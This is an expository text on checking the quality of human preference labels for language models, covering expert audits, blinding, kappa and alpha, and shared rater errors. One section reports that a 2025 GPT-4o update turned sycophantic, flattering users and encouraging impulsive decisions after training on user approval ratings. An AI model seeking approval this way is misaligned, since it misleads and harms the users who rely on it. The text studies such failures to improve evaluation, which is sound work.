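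An expert who knows what the rater chose may go along with it. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) has some evidence of this. Experts judged answers to research questions, then saw where a language model's judgments differed and the model's reasons. They could keep their own judgment or switch. They tended to defer to the model more often on questions near their field than on questions squarely within it. The evidence is weak because the experiment covered only 20 questions and the experts stood by their own answers at similar rates in both settings. Some of the switches were also probably corrections, and an audit that shows experts the rater's choice can't distinguish those from deference.

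Other clues need to be hidden along with the first label. If the original software showed the rater's choice on the left, keeping the same order reveals that choice, and an expert who knows that a comparison was sampled because it looked suspicious will look for a mistake. The experts in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* therefore saw pooled, shuffled cases without the label that had led to each selection. In *They Are Not the Same* (2026), a study of what causes emotions in conversation, three annotators re-labelled difficult cases without seeing the existing label, where it came from, or which group of test cases they were working on.

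*ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026), a paper on ranking products for online shops, illustrates the whole method, although its auditor was an AI model. For each comparison, the auditor saw a shopper's query and two product descriptions in random order. It gave all its verdicts before seeing the labels, and it agreed with 43 of the 45 (95% interval 85% to 99%). The paper describes this result as a check on consistency rather than an estimate of accuracy.

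Experts also need to work separately. *StrictPRMBench* originally reported results from three independent experts, but withdrew the claim after an inspection showed that the three completed workbooks were byte-for-byte identical and so represented at most one expert's work.

Many projects ask reviewers to approve or correct existing labels, which is quicker. For *SciArena* (2025), where scientists vote on answers to questions about the research literature, three team members each reviewed 50 votes from a random sample of 150. They sorted the usable votes into "clearly reasonable", "vague" and "wrong". The "vague" category keeps defensible matters of taste from being counted as mistakes.

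But the reviewers had to see each vote to grade it. Only one reviewer saw each vote, so the project could not tell how often two reviewers would have disagreed. The categories are also a problem because they define a clearly reasonable vote as one that "would be widely agreed upon" and a wrong vote as one that most reviewers would probably reject. By that standard, a vote for the false explanation of lift would count as clearly reasonable if most people would have voted the same way.

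Asking experts to approve existing labels also tends to produce flattering figures, because a reviewer can approve a label without working out the answer. In *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese test of AI systems for recruitment, experts accepted or revised suggested labels for most tasks, and a final audit passed 395 of 400 records, or 98.75%. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a second expert labelled 100 chatbot responses without seeing the first expert's labels, and the two agreed 77.5% of the time. The tasks were different, and the *EHR-Bench* records had already been through several rounds of review, so blinding does not explain the whole gap.

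A project can have both advantages if the expert chooses a response first and sees the rater's choice afterwards. Her blind choice stays on record, and she can then classify any disagreement as a clear error by the rater, a matter of taste, or her own mistake.

### Experts who disagree with each other

The share of differences is not the raters' error rate, because experts make mistakes as well. Suppose raters are wrong on a share *r* of comparisons and experts on a share *e*, and that their mistakes are independent. With only two responses to choose from, they differ whenever exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of differences is *D* = *r*(1 − *e*) + *e*(1 − *r*). Solving for the raters' error rate gives

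$$r = \frac{D - e}{1 - 2e}$$

To find *e*, the manager can have two experts judge the same sample separately. If they disagree on 18%, each is wrong about 10% of the time, since 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. With *D* at 22.5%, the raters' error rate is about 16%. If an expert makes the same mistakes as the raters, the expert will confirm their wrong labels, and the raters' true error rate will be higher than the one calculated.

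Experts can disagree a great deal when judgments are partly a matter of taste. *Ideation Arena* (2026) asked specialists to compare research ideas generated by language models. On the 3,888 comparisons with at least two expert judgments, the experts agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time. A single expert auditing such data would therefore differ from the raters on about two comparisons in five, even if the raters were equally qualified specialists. Agreement also varies by field. In the Redpine evaluation, experts agreed well about sepsis but barely better than chance about immunology.

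The rule for settling disagreements between experts also affects the result. University experts audited *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a benchmark of very hard questions, by reviewing samples of 200 questions, and the question writers could answer their objections. In a further review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the disagreement rate was about 18%, but it would have been 25% if one dissenting reviewer had been enough to flag a question. Readers therefore need to know the number of experts and the rule for deciding between them to interpret an audit figure.

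### How OpenAI checked its raters in 2020

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues gave the most detailed early account of such checks in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), where they trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. In an earlier project, some of the same researchers had ended up with summaries that copied heavily from the source, which the raters considered good but the researchers considered poor. The researchers might not have noticed this difference if they had looked only at how well the raters agreed with each other.

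For the new project, the researchers did many comparisons themselves, hired a few raters, discussed disagreements with them, and only then wrote instructions for a larger group. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons, and the researchers sometimes showed them immediately which summary they had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. In the main work, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before reading the original post, then recorded a preference on a nine-point scale.

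Most comparisons got only one label, but 10% to 20% of each rater's work came from a shared calibration pool so the researchers could measure how often raters agreed and show them where they differed. The researchers occasionally labeled comparisons themselves. When calculating agreement, they excluded comparisons on which either person was indifferent, so a rater choosing at random would have agreed with them half the time.

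| Who agreed | Comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rater and researcher | Summaries from one small model | 77% ± 2 |
| Two researchers | Summaries from one small model | 73% ± 4 |
| Rater and researcher | Estimated average for the training data | 73% ± 3 |
| Two raters | Training data | 72% |
| Rater and researcher | Least proficient raters, hardest comparisons | about 65% |
| Rater and researcher | Most proficient raters, easiest comparisons | about 85% |
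| Two researchers | Hardest comparisons | about 65% |
| Two researchers | Easiest comparisons | about 80% |
| Two researchers | After discussing the comparisons | about 95% |

The safer reading of the first two rows is that the trained raters had become about as close to the researchers as the researchers were to one another. The raters' agreement with the researchers was four points higher than the researchers' agreement with each other, but the margins in the paper are single standard errors, and the standard error of that difference is about 4.5 points. Because the researchers disagreed among themselves more than a quarter of the time, even a perfect rater could hardly have scored much higher against them.

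Agreement was much lower on difficult comparisons. Among the researchers alone, it fell from about 80% to 65% when both summaries came from the same well-trained model. A language model's responses become more alike in quality as it improves, so the weekly rate of disagreement can rise even when raters are as careful as before. A manager comparing two weeks therefore needs a similar mix of easy and hard comparisons in each.

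On comparisons with enough labels, a single rater matched the researchers 72% of the time, and the most common choice of three raters matched them 77% of the time. Independent mistakes would produce a similar gain. If raters and researchers were each right 83% of the time on every comparison, a single label would match a researcher's 72% of the time, and a majority of three would match it 78% of the time. Much of the disagreement was therefore probably random error, but this calculation can't detect mistakes that raters and researchers had in common.

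The researchers fired the weakest raters, but discarding labels did not improve the reward model. For each rater, they calculated how confident a label had to be for its expected agreement with the researchers to reach 80%. Labels below that threshold were less useful than the others, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Excluding the raters with lower agreement did not help either.

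This seems to count against keeping only raters who agree with experts. One likely reason is that a rater who agrees with researchers 65% of the time still adds some information, which the reward model loses when she is removed. The worst raters were also already gone, and some of the low agreement came from hard comparisons. If the human labels used to test the reward model contained the same shared error as the other labels, removing the raters responsible would not have improved its score.

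Stiennon and colleagues could treat their own judgment as the standard because they defined the task as producing good summaries "according to our judgments". They warned against doing the same where people reasonably disagree about how a model should behave.

### Agreement after discussion

The 95% agreement in their account came after discussion, when the raters' judgments were no longer independent, so it may not show how accurate careful experts can be. Two raters could have come to agree for several reasons. One may have pointed out an invented detail that the other had missed. They may have agreed on a convention, for instance that leaving out the main point is worse than getting a minor one wrong. Or one may have given way to a more senior or more stubborn colleague.

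The first of these makes the labels more accurate, the second makes them more consistent, and the third does neither. The figure does show that most of the disagreements were not firm differences of taste, since people rarely talk each other out of those. To find out more, the researchers could have given the disputed comparisons to someone who had not heard the discussion. They could also have tested whether the two researchers agreed more often on new comparisons, judged separately. Agreement should rise on those if the two had learned something or settled on a convention, but not if one had only deferred to the other.

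Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe a workflow in which experts judge independently before they discuss. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal, tax and news information, uses it to obtain expert labels for checking AI judges. The company first checks the guidelines for faults, such as ambiguous definitions. Several experts then label a calibration batch, each working alone. The batch is deliberately full of difficult cases, so its agreement rate tests the guidelines rather than estimating agreement on the real data. The experts meet only after this labeling, to discuss their differences and revise the guidelines.

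The experts then label the full set independently, and the project team measures their agreement before anyone changes a label. The experts discuss only the cases they disagree on, and a neutral expert decides any deadlock so that the more persistent person does not win by default. Chen and colleagues use the reconciled labels as the standard rather than a majority vote. They also advise matching experts to narrow specialties, since a good cardiologist may be a poor judge of oncology.

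Chen and colleagues recommend this order from experience, not from an experiment. Its advantage is that the project has two figures, one from before the discussion and one from after. In *ParanoiaEval* (2026), a test of whether coding agents do unnecessary work, two experts also reviewed each case alone first. They then discussed every disagreement until they agreed on a common record, and the project kept only those common records. Agreement on the final records is therefore 100% by design, and only the earlier, separate judgments can show how hard the cases were. In both projects, experts discuss only the cases on which they differ, so they do not recheck a label that they all got wrong.

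### Two verdicts on Chatbot Arena

Two re-ratings of Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, produced very different results. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), visitors to the site write their own prompts, get answers from two unnamed models, and vote for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Voters receive no training.

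In 2024 the Arena researchers drew 160 of these contests at random. Each compared GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, with either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo, both much weaker. The experts were Berkeley graduate students, who did not know which model had written which answer and checked facts with a search engine.

| GPT-4-Turbo against | Voters and expert 1 | Voters and expert 2 | Two experts |
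|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

The researchers concluded that the votes were of decent quality. They found that experts agreed with each other 5 to 10 percentage points more often than with voters, and attributed most of this gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. They attributed most of the disagreement between experts to prompts without a right answer.

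The gap is less regular than that range suggests. It averages about 14 points in the contests with Llama and 1 point in those with GPT-3.5, where one expert agreed with the voters more often than with the other expert. Even with a full 160 contests per pairing, each figure would have a margin of error of about five to seven points. The win rates show a clearer difference, as the experts, who checked the facts, gave the weaker models fewer wins than voters did. Voters gave GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the wins against Llama, while the experts gave it 89.4% and 86.9%. Against GPT-3.5, voters gave it 76.3%, and the experts gave it 82.5% and 89.4%. This doesn't prove that voters shared a mistake, because careless clicking would also have helped the weaker models by pulling the results towards 50%.

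Surge AI, which supplies developers with specialist raters, later reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It published two examples. In one, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The areas are about 64 and 117 square inches, so the voter was wrong. In the other, the winning answer misplaced a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI argues that voters skim for two seconds and reward length, bold headings and emojis.

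The difference between the two reviews is too large to be due to chance. The 2024 experts disagreed with 17% to 27% of votes, while Surge AI disagreed with 52%, with a margin of error of only about four points. If every vote were a choice between two answers, voters who tossed a coin would disagree with Surge AI half the time. Either the votes were no better than random by Surge AI's standards, or something about how they were selected or counted raised the figure.

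Surge AI does not explain how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers saw the votes first, or how it counted ties. Any of these could greatly affect the result. For example, reviewers who are looking for bad votes are more likely to find them, and four buttons allow more ways to disagree than two. Both checks also have a possible conflict of interest, since Surge AI sells the careful human judgment that it finds missing from the Arena, and the Arena researchers were checking their own website.

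Some of the difference may be real. The 2024 study compared one strong model with two weak ones, which makes the better response easier to pick, and Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement falls as responses get closer in quality. Surge AI also claims that Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 model to win Arena votes, and tuning of that kind would make misleading comparisons more common. The 2024 study is better evidence because its method is open to inspection, but its three models are long out of date. Surge AI's examples prove that voters sometimes reward a false answer, but its 52% figure is too poorly documented to show how often they do.

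### When OpenAI overruled its expert testers

An expert's doubts are useful only if someone acts on them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company's checks failed to stop the update.

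Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests and had experienced staff talk to the model. It then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions. The automated tests looked good and the users seemed to like the new model. Some of the expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions, and it chose to launch.

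The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI wrote that the launch was "the wrong call" and that the testers had been noticing a problem its other measures missed.

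The testers talked to a finished model rather than re-rating preference labels, and OpenAI does not report that they judged a sample blind or counted anything. But as in an audit, the judgments of a few experts conflicted with a much larger number of ordinary ones. The user data was also less independent than it looked, because the A/B test relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a new training signal based on the same kind of rating. OpenAI believes this signal weakened the main one that had kept sycophancy in check. The model had been trained to earn users' approval and did so in the test, so a larger test would only have made that result more precise.

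Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that he thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the experts. That is hard to dispute in hindsight, but a single case can't show how often such doubts are justified, and a company that stopped for every vague misgiving would release very little. The testers could have made a stronger case with a blind comparison of a few hundred pairs of responses from the old and new versions. They would then have had a preference rate with a margin of error instead of an impression, and reading the responses side by side might have helped them identify the problem. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over a model's behavior even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

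## Agreement rates: how they are computed and what they have shown

The agreement rate compares raters with one another instead of with an expert. The same ratings can produce a high or low rate, depending on how one corrects for chance agreement and which ratings one excludes.

### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

Suppose that two raters label the same 100 comparisons, each with a first and a second response.

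| | Rater 2 picks the first | Rater 2 picks the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 picks the first | 38 | 14 | 52 |
| Rater 1 picks the second | 13 | 35 | 48 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

They chose the same response 38 + 35 = 73 times, so their agreement rate, or percentage agreement, is 73%. Two people clicking at random would have matched about half the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

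$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_e$ is the agreement rate expected if each rater kept her own totals but distributed her choices at random across the items. Both would pick the first response with probability 0.52 × 0.51 = 0.265, and both would pick the second with probability 0.48 × 0.49 = 0.235. These add up to 0.50, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.46. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

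When software shuffles the two responses, each is equally likely to come first, so $p_e$ stays close to one half and kappa is twice the agreement rate minus one. An agreement rate of 73% is therefore equivalent to a kappa of 0.46. Raters could reach this rate if, out of 100 comparisons, they were sure of 46 and tossed coins on the other 54, matching on 27 of those by luck. They could also reach it if every comparison were equally hard and each rater made independent mistakes on 16% of them, so the agreement rate alone isn't enough to distinguish the two situations.

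Kappa also depends on how the manager labels the options. Suppose she records whether each rater picked the stronger or the weaker of two models, and both raters pick the stronger one 80% of the time. They still agree on 73 comparisons, but chance agreement is now 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so kappa falls to 0.16 even though the raters' choices are the same. The lower figure is the useful one if she wants to know whether the raters agree on anything beyond which model is usually better.

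*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the disagreement between labels on the same comparison, and $D_e$ is the disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. In the example, $D_o$ is 0.27. The pool holds 200 labels, 103 for the first response and 97 for the second, so two random labels differ with probability 2 × 103 × 97/(200 × 199), or 0.502. Alpha is 1 − 0.27/0.502, which is again 0.46. Alpha has the advantage that it works with any number of raters, allows for comparisons that some of them skipped, and can treat "A is slightly better" and "A is much better" as a smaller disagreement than "A is better" and "B is better".

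Some projects with three or more raters report how often each rater matches the majority. Counting the rater's own vote in that majority inflates the figure. If three raters chose between two responses by tossing coins, each would match the majority 75% of the time, because all three would agree a quarter of the time and two would outvote the third otherwise. HREF avoided this by comparing each rater only with the other three.

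### When almost every label is the same

Two annotators can agree on nearly every item and still have a kappa of zero. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether AI assistants act on a user's remembered preference only when they should. Each item pairs a situation in which the preference should guide the answer with one in which it should not. Two annotators separately checked 200 items. When they judged whether the two situations made a properly controlled pair, one accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, which gives a kappa of zero.

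The two annotators agreed on 99.5% of the items. An annotator who accepts everything will match the other on 99.5% of items whatever the items contain, so chance agreement is also 99.5% and kappa is 0. The annotators accepted 397 and 394 of 400 situations when judging whether the user's request sounded natural and answerable, and they never rejected the same one. Their agreement was 97.75%, chance agreement was 97.77%, and kappa was −0.01.

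There were so few rejections that there is almost no evidence about whether the annotators would reject the same things, so these kappas don't show that they were careless. The same problem arises when raters look for harmful responses in data that is nearly all harmless, since a rater who marks everything harmless without reading it will agree with a careful one almost every time. The manager needs to know how often raters agree on the rare cases, and she may have to add more of those to find out. The *PairPref* annotators agreed 99.25% of the time on whether the preference should apply, with a kappa of 0.985, and the design called for "yes" in half of those situations.

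Even that figure measures only how well the annotators matched each other. Lu and colleagues had reworded 112 situations before the check and kept the original labels for comparison. On 16 of the 200 items, both annotators reversed the original labels, applying the preference in the situation labeled for setting it aside and setting it aside in the one labeled for applying it. All 16 were among the reworded items, so the new wording had probably changed the right answer. The reversals did not lower the agreement rate, because both annotators made them.

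### Why correlation is no substitute

When raters score responses instead of picking one, researchers sometimes report the correlation between the raters' scores, which measures how closely the scores rise and fall together. If one rater gives three responses 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, the highest possible, although the raters never gave the same response the same score.

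Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, found this problem in their own earlier work. They had asked eight language models to sum up the emotion in a sentence with one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers then scored every model's emojis for 290 sentences on a five-point scale, giving 6,960 scores. The correlations between pairs of raters were 0.17 or 0.18, which Sadab and Sakhawat first described as "low but positive agreement". But the raters' average scores differed, at 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Alpha, which counts such differences as disagreement, was 0.014, with a 95% interval that included zero.

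The raters also ranked the eight models differently, with rank correlations of −0.36, 0.07 and 0.00 between their orderings. This matters even to a project that only needs to know which response is better. Such a project could ignore the difference between a generous rater and a strict one if both put responses in the same order. Dropping one rater changed the winning model in two cases out of three, and one model came first or last depending on whose scores the researchers left out.

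More sentences would not have solved this. Sadab and Sakhawat estimated the reliability of the model ranking as

$$G = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{sr}^2}{n_r} + \dfrac{\sigma_{ps}^2}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma_{psr}^2}{n_p n_r}}$$

where $n_r$ is the number of raters and $n_p$ the number of sentences. The term $\sigma_s^2$ stands for real differences between models, and $\sigma_{sr}^2$ for each rater's leaning towards particular models. The last two terms cover models that do well on particular sentences and whatever noise remains. Extra sentences shrink only those two, because a rater who likes one model's style likes it on every sentence. With three raters, no number of sentences would bring *G* to the conventional standard of 0.8. With 290 sentences, it would take 27 raters. Even that may be optimistic, since the raters disagreed about the models more than the models' average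 scores differed, which leaves little sign of a real difference to measure.

### InstructGPT's two groups of raters

The best-known agreement rates for preference labels come from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data company. Candidates first took a screening test in which they

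- flagged sensitive text, such as toxic, sexual or political material;
- ranked several responses to the same prompt by quality;
- wrote their own replies to sensitive prompts;
- named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and graded the written replies from 1 to 7. They looked for at least 75% agreement on flags and on rankings, and a grade of 6 for the replies. The cutoffs were soft, and the final choice was a matter of judgment.

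The raters who passed agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A second group, hired from the same suppliers, took no screening test and produced no training data. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points). If chance agreement is 50%, the two kappas are about 0.45 and 0.55.

The 4.7-point gap is too large to be due to chance, but it does not show that the screening did harm. The test selected people for noticing sensitive content and agreeing with the researchers, not for agreeing with each other, and a team chosen to cover many topics and cultural groups may well disagree more often. The paper does not explain the gap, which could also have arisen if the unscreened group had an easier set of comparisons. The higher rate also does not show that the unscreened raters were more accurate. If polished falsehoods fooled them more easily, they would agree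 more often while making more mistakes.

Ouyang and colleagues call their agreement rates "quite high" for such a complex task, but later cite the figure of about 73% as a sign that raters disagree on many examples. Both descriptions are fair. OpenAI's researchers had agreed with one another at about the same rate when they compared summaries in 2020, but a rate of about 73% still means that raters disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons.

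Most comparisons in the training data had a label from only one contractor, because a second label costs money. The researchers could therefore use the agreement rate to estimate how many labels a second rater would have disputed, but not to identify which ones.

InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine responses to a prompt at once, which also affects how precisely agreement can be measured. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 comparisons, and a rater who misreads the prompt may get most of them wrong. If two raters rank nine responses to each of 100 prompts, their agreement rate is computed from 3,600 comparisons, but these come from only 100 prompts. Treating the comparisons as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points around a rate of 73%. If the raters agreed on either all or none of the comparisons from each prompt, the margin would be nearly 9 points. The true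 margin lies in between, and resampling whole prompts would give a better estimate of it.

In another experiment, Ouyang and colleagues split the raters into five groups, trained reward models on the labels from four of them, and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The small drop shows that the models mostly learned preferences the raters shared, which would include any shared errors.

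### How the figure moves while the labels stay the same

As OpenAI found with summaries, raters agree less often when the responses are close in quality. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, five experts ranked AI-written reports answering research questions, with two experts judging each set. The same experts, following the same rules, agreed 73.1% of the time when the reports came from the best and worst of six systems, but 55.3% when they came from the best two.

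Ties have an even larger effect. Across all six systems the experts agreed 55.0% of the time when a tie from one expert and a clear choice from the other counted as a disagreement. Under a more lenient rule the figure rose to 82.9%. The paper describes that rule as half credit, but half credit on the 45% of pairs in dispute could add at most 22.5 points. The figure fits full credit much better. In that case, the experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs, only one of them declared a tie on 27.9%, and they chose opposite reports on 17.1%. The same verdicts could then produce any of these rates:

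| Treatment of pairs where only one expert declared a tie | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Count as disagreement | 55.0% |
| Give half credit | 69.0% |
| Leave out | 76.3% |
| Count as agreement | 82.9% |

Allowing ties also lowers chance agreement. If experts use "A", "B" and "tie" equally often, they match by chance a third of the time, compared with half the time with only two options, so 55% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.33 rather than 0.10.

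Agreement rates also depend on the unit being counted. The annotators for *PairPref* marked which of four candidate replies were acceptable in each situation. They agreed on 87.7% of individual replies, but their full lists of acceptable replies matched in only 62.0% of situations, because disagreeing on one reply is enough to make two lists differ.

The most direct way to raise the agreement rate is to discard disputed comparisons. If the two raters in the first example discard 15 of their 27 disagreements, they agree on 73 of the remaining 85 comparisons. The rate rises from 73% to 86% and kappa from 0.46 to 0.72, even though no label has been corrected. If they discard all 27, the rate rises to 100% and kappa to 1.

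Jin, Yuan and colleagues (*Omni-Reward*, 2025) discarded disputed items when they built a test for reward models that covers text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students wrote criteria for judging each pair of responses, then independently labelled the pair against each criterion. The researchers removed 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too narrow, and another 15% because the students could not agree on a preference, which left 3,725 samples. The researchers report an alpha of 0.701, which they call substantial agreement, but do not state whether they calculated it before or after removing the disputed samples.

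The agreement rate shows how well the three students could apply the criteria only if it was calculated before the disputed items were removed; otherwise it mainly reflects the filter. Dropping disputed items is reasonable when the aim is a test with clear answers, but the remaining items are easier than the task they came from. The filter also keeps every item on which the students made the same mistake.

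Published rates are therefore hard to compare. According to *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, other tests of AI research reports found expert agreement of 68% (OpenScholar), 68.4% (DeepResearch Bench) and 84% (ResearchQA), while DeepResearchGym reported a kappa of 0.87. With two equally common options, that kappa would correspond to about 94% agreement. These projects compared three to seven systems, and the paper attributes its own lower rate partly to its strict treatment of ties and the similar quality of several systems. A useful report of an agreement rate would state which models wrote the responses, how the project counted ties, and how many comparisons it had already discarded.

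### Asking the same rater twice

A manager can also have a rater label the same comparison twice and check whether the labels match. This helps separate slips from lasting differences of opinion between raters. Suppose a rater has a settled view of every comparison but accidentally records the opposite one time in ten. Her two labels match if she slips neither time or both times, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Two raters with identical views who slip equally often would also match 82% of the time.

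If those two raters match only 73% of the time, slips cannot explain all their disagreement. Suppose that their settled views differ on a share *d* of comparisons. On these, their labels match only when exactly one of them slips, which happens 18% of the time. Their agreement rate is then

$$0.82(1-d) + 0.18d = 0.82 - 0.64d$$

and setting this to 0.73 gives *d* of about 14%. Extra care would reduce the slips but would leave that 14% alone. To reduce it, the manager would have to clarify the instructions, settle a question of fact or accept that the raters have different tastes.

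A repeated comparison should come long enough after the first showing that the rater has forgotten her answer, and the two responses should swap places. The swap makes a rater who always clicks on the left contradict herself every time, whereas she would match herself every time if the order stayed the same.

In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, removing the raters who contradicted themselves most flipped many of the majority verdicts. The flips don't show whether the original or the new verdicts were right. A manager who applies such a filter should compare the results with and without it, and have someone review the comparisons where the verdict changed.

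Repeat items reveal nothing about settled mistakes, because a rater who believes the false explanation of lift will choose it both times.

### What low agreement reveals

Breaking an overall agreement rate down by rater makes it more useful. Suppose five raters label the same comparisons and each makes independent mistakes 10% of the time. Every pair of raters then agrees on about 82% of the comparisons. If one rater starts clicking at random, her agreement with each of the others falls to 50%, and the average over all ten pairs falls to 69%. The average shows only that something is wrong, while the pairwise rates show which rater is responsible, because the four low ones all involve her.

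If agreement is low among all raters, but only on some kinds of comparison, the likely cause is the instructions or the difficulty of the task. InstructGPT's raters were told to put helpfulness first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Two careful raters following different versions could disagree about the same comparison even if each applied their version correctly.

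Disagreement can also reflect legitimate differences in what people value. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, one expert's rankings followed her ratings of how relevant and complete the reports were, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims. More training might have made them agree, but only by teaching at least one of them to report someone else's priorities. Asking about each quality separately, or naming the criterion as Jin and colleagues did, keeps such differences from looking like mistakes. A majority vote may also be the wrong way to settle disagreements about values. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority group, the views of raters from that group might deserve more weight.

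Low agreement can also expose a bias if some raters don't share it. One of the three people scoring emojis gave about a third of a point more for each additional emoji, while another gave no extra credit for length, which helped keep their agreement low. If all three had rewarded length equally, their scores would have agreed more, and the researchers would have had less reason to look for the bias.

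## Why agreement can stay high when raters share an error

Agreement rates measure how consistently raters label the same comparisons. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), an overview of agreement measures for language data, treats high agreement as a sign of clear guidelines and reproducible labels. It often is, but agreement can also be high when many labels are wrong, if raters tend to make their mistakes on the same comparisons.

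### Two ways to agree

When a comparison has a right answer, two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose one is right with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability *pq* and both are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

Raters who stumble over the same comparisons will both be wrong more often than that. Call the excess *c*, the covariance of their errors. Each rater's own error rate stays the same, so every extra comparison that both get wrong leaves one fewer that only the first gets wrong and one fewer that only the second gets wrong. The four outcomes have to add up to 1, so the probability that both are right also rises by *c*. The agreement rate is therefore

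$$A = pq + (1-p)(1-q) + 2c$$

In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), Platanios, Blum and Mitchell derived an equivalent equation for programs that sort things into categories. They also noticed that the equation is symmetric. For two equally accurate raters with independent errors, *A* is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which doesn't change when *p* is replaced with 1 − *p*. Raters who are right 90% of the time agree on 82% of comparisons, and so do raters who are right 10% of the time. To choose between the two answers, they assumed that every program does better than chance. That assumption is usually reasonable for raters on average, but it is false for misleading comparisons.

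### A batch of 1,000 comparisons

Suppose a batch contains 1,000 comparisons. On 900 ordinary ones, each rater is right 85% of the time. The other 100 are misleading, like the wing comparison, and each rater is right on only 10% of them. The raters never confer, and their errors are independent within each type of comparison. The table compares this batch with one in which each rater is right on 90% of those 100 comparisons.

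| | Right on 10% of the 100 | Right on 90% of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the 900 | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| Agreement on the 100 | 82% | 82% |
| Agreement overall | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| Accuracy overall | 77.5% | 85.5% |

Accuracy differs by eight points between the two cases, but agreement is identical. In both, about nine raters in ten choose the same response on each of the 100 comparisons, and the only difference is which response is better. The two sets of labels would look the same, so no statistic computed from the labels alone, including kappa, can tell them apart. Agreement is even higher on the misleading comparisons than on the ordinary ones.

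A manager who assumed independent errors and equal accuracy on every comparison would solve *p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.7525 and get an accuracy of 85.5%. That is correct for the second batch but eight points too high for the first, where accuracy is 77.5%. Independent raters with 77.5% accuracy on every kind of comparison would agree only 65.1% of the time. In the first batch, all the raters do badly on the same 100 comparisons, so *c* is about 0.05 and the term 2*c* adds 10.1 points to the agreement rate.

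*Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives an identity that clarifies the effect. For two raters, the first rater's accuracy minus their agreement rate equals the second rater's error rate minus twice the share of comparisons that both get wrong. Agreement therefore understates the first rater's accuracy if she repeats fewer than half of the second rater's errors, and overstates it if she repeats more than half. She repeats 15% of them on the ordinary comparisons and 90% on the misleading ones. Over the whole batch she repeats 45%, so the agreement rate of 75.3% happens to be close to her true accuracy of 77.5%. A manager who compared the two rates on this batch might wrongly conclude that agreement is a good estimate of accuracy in general.

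Having only two options makes the problem worse, because everyone who is wrong picks the same response. Wrong answers to an open question, such as how many moons Jupiter has, tend to differ from one another.

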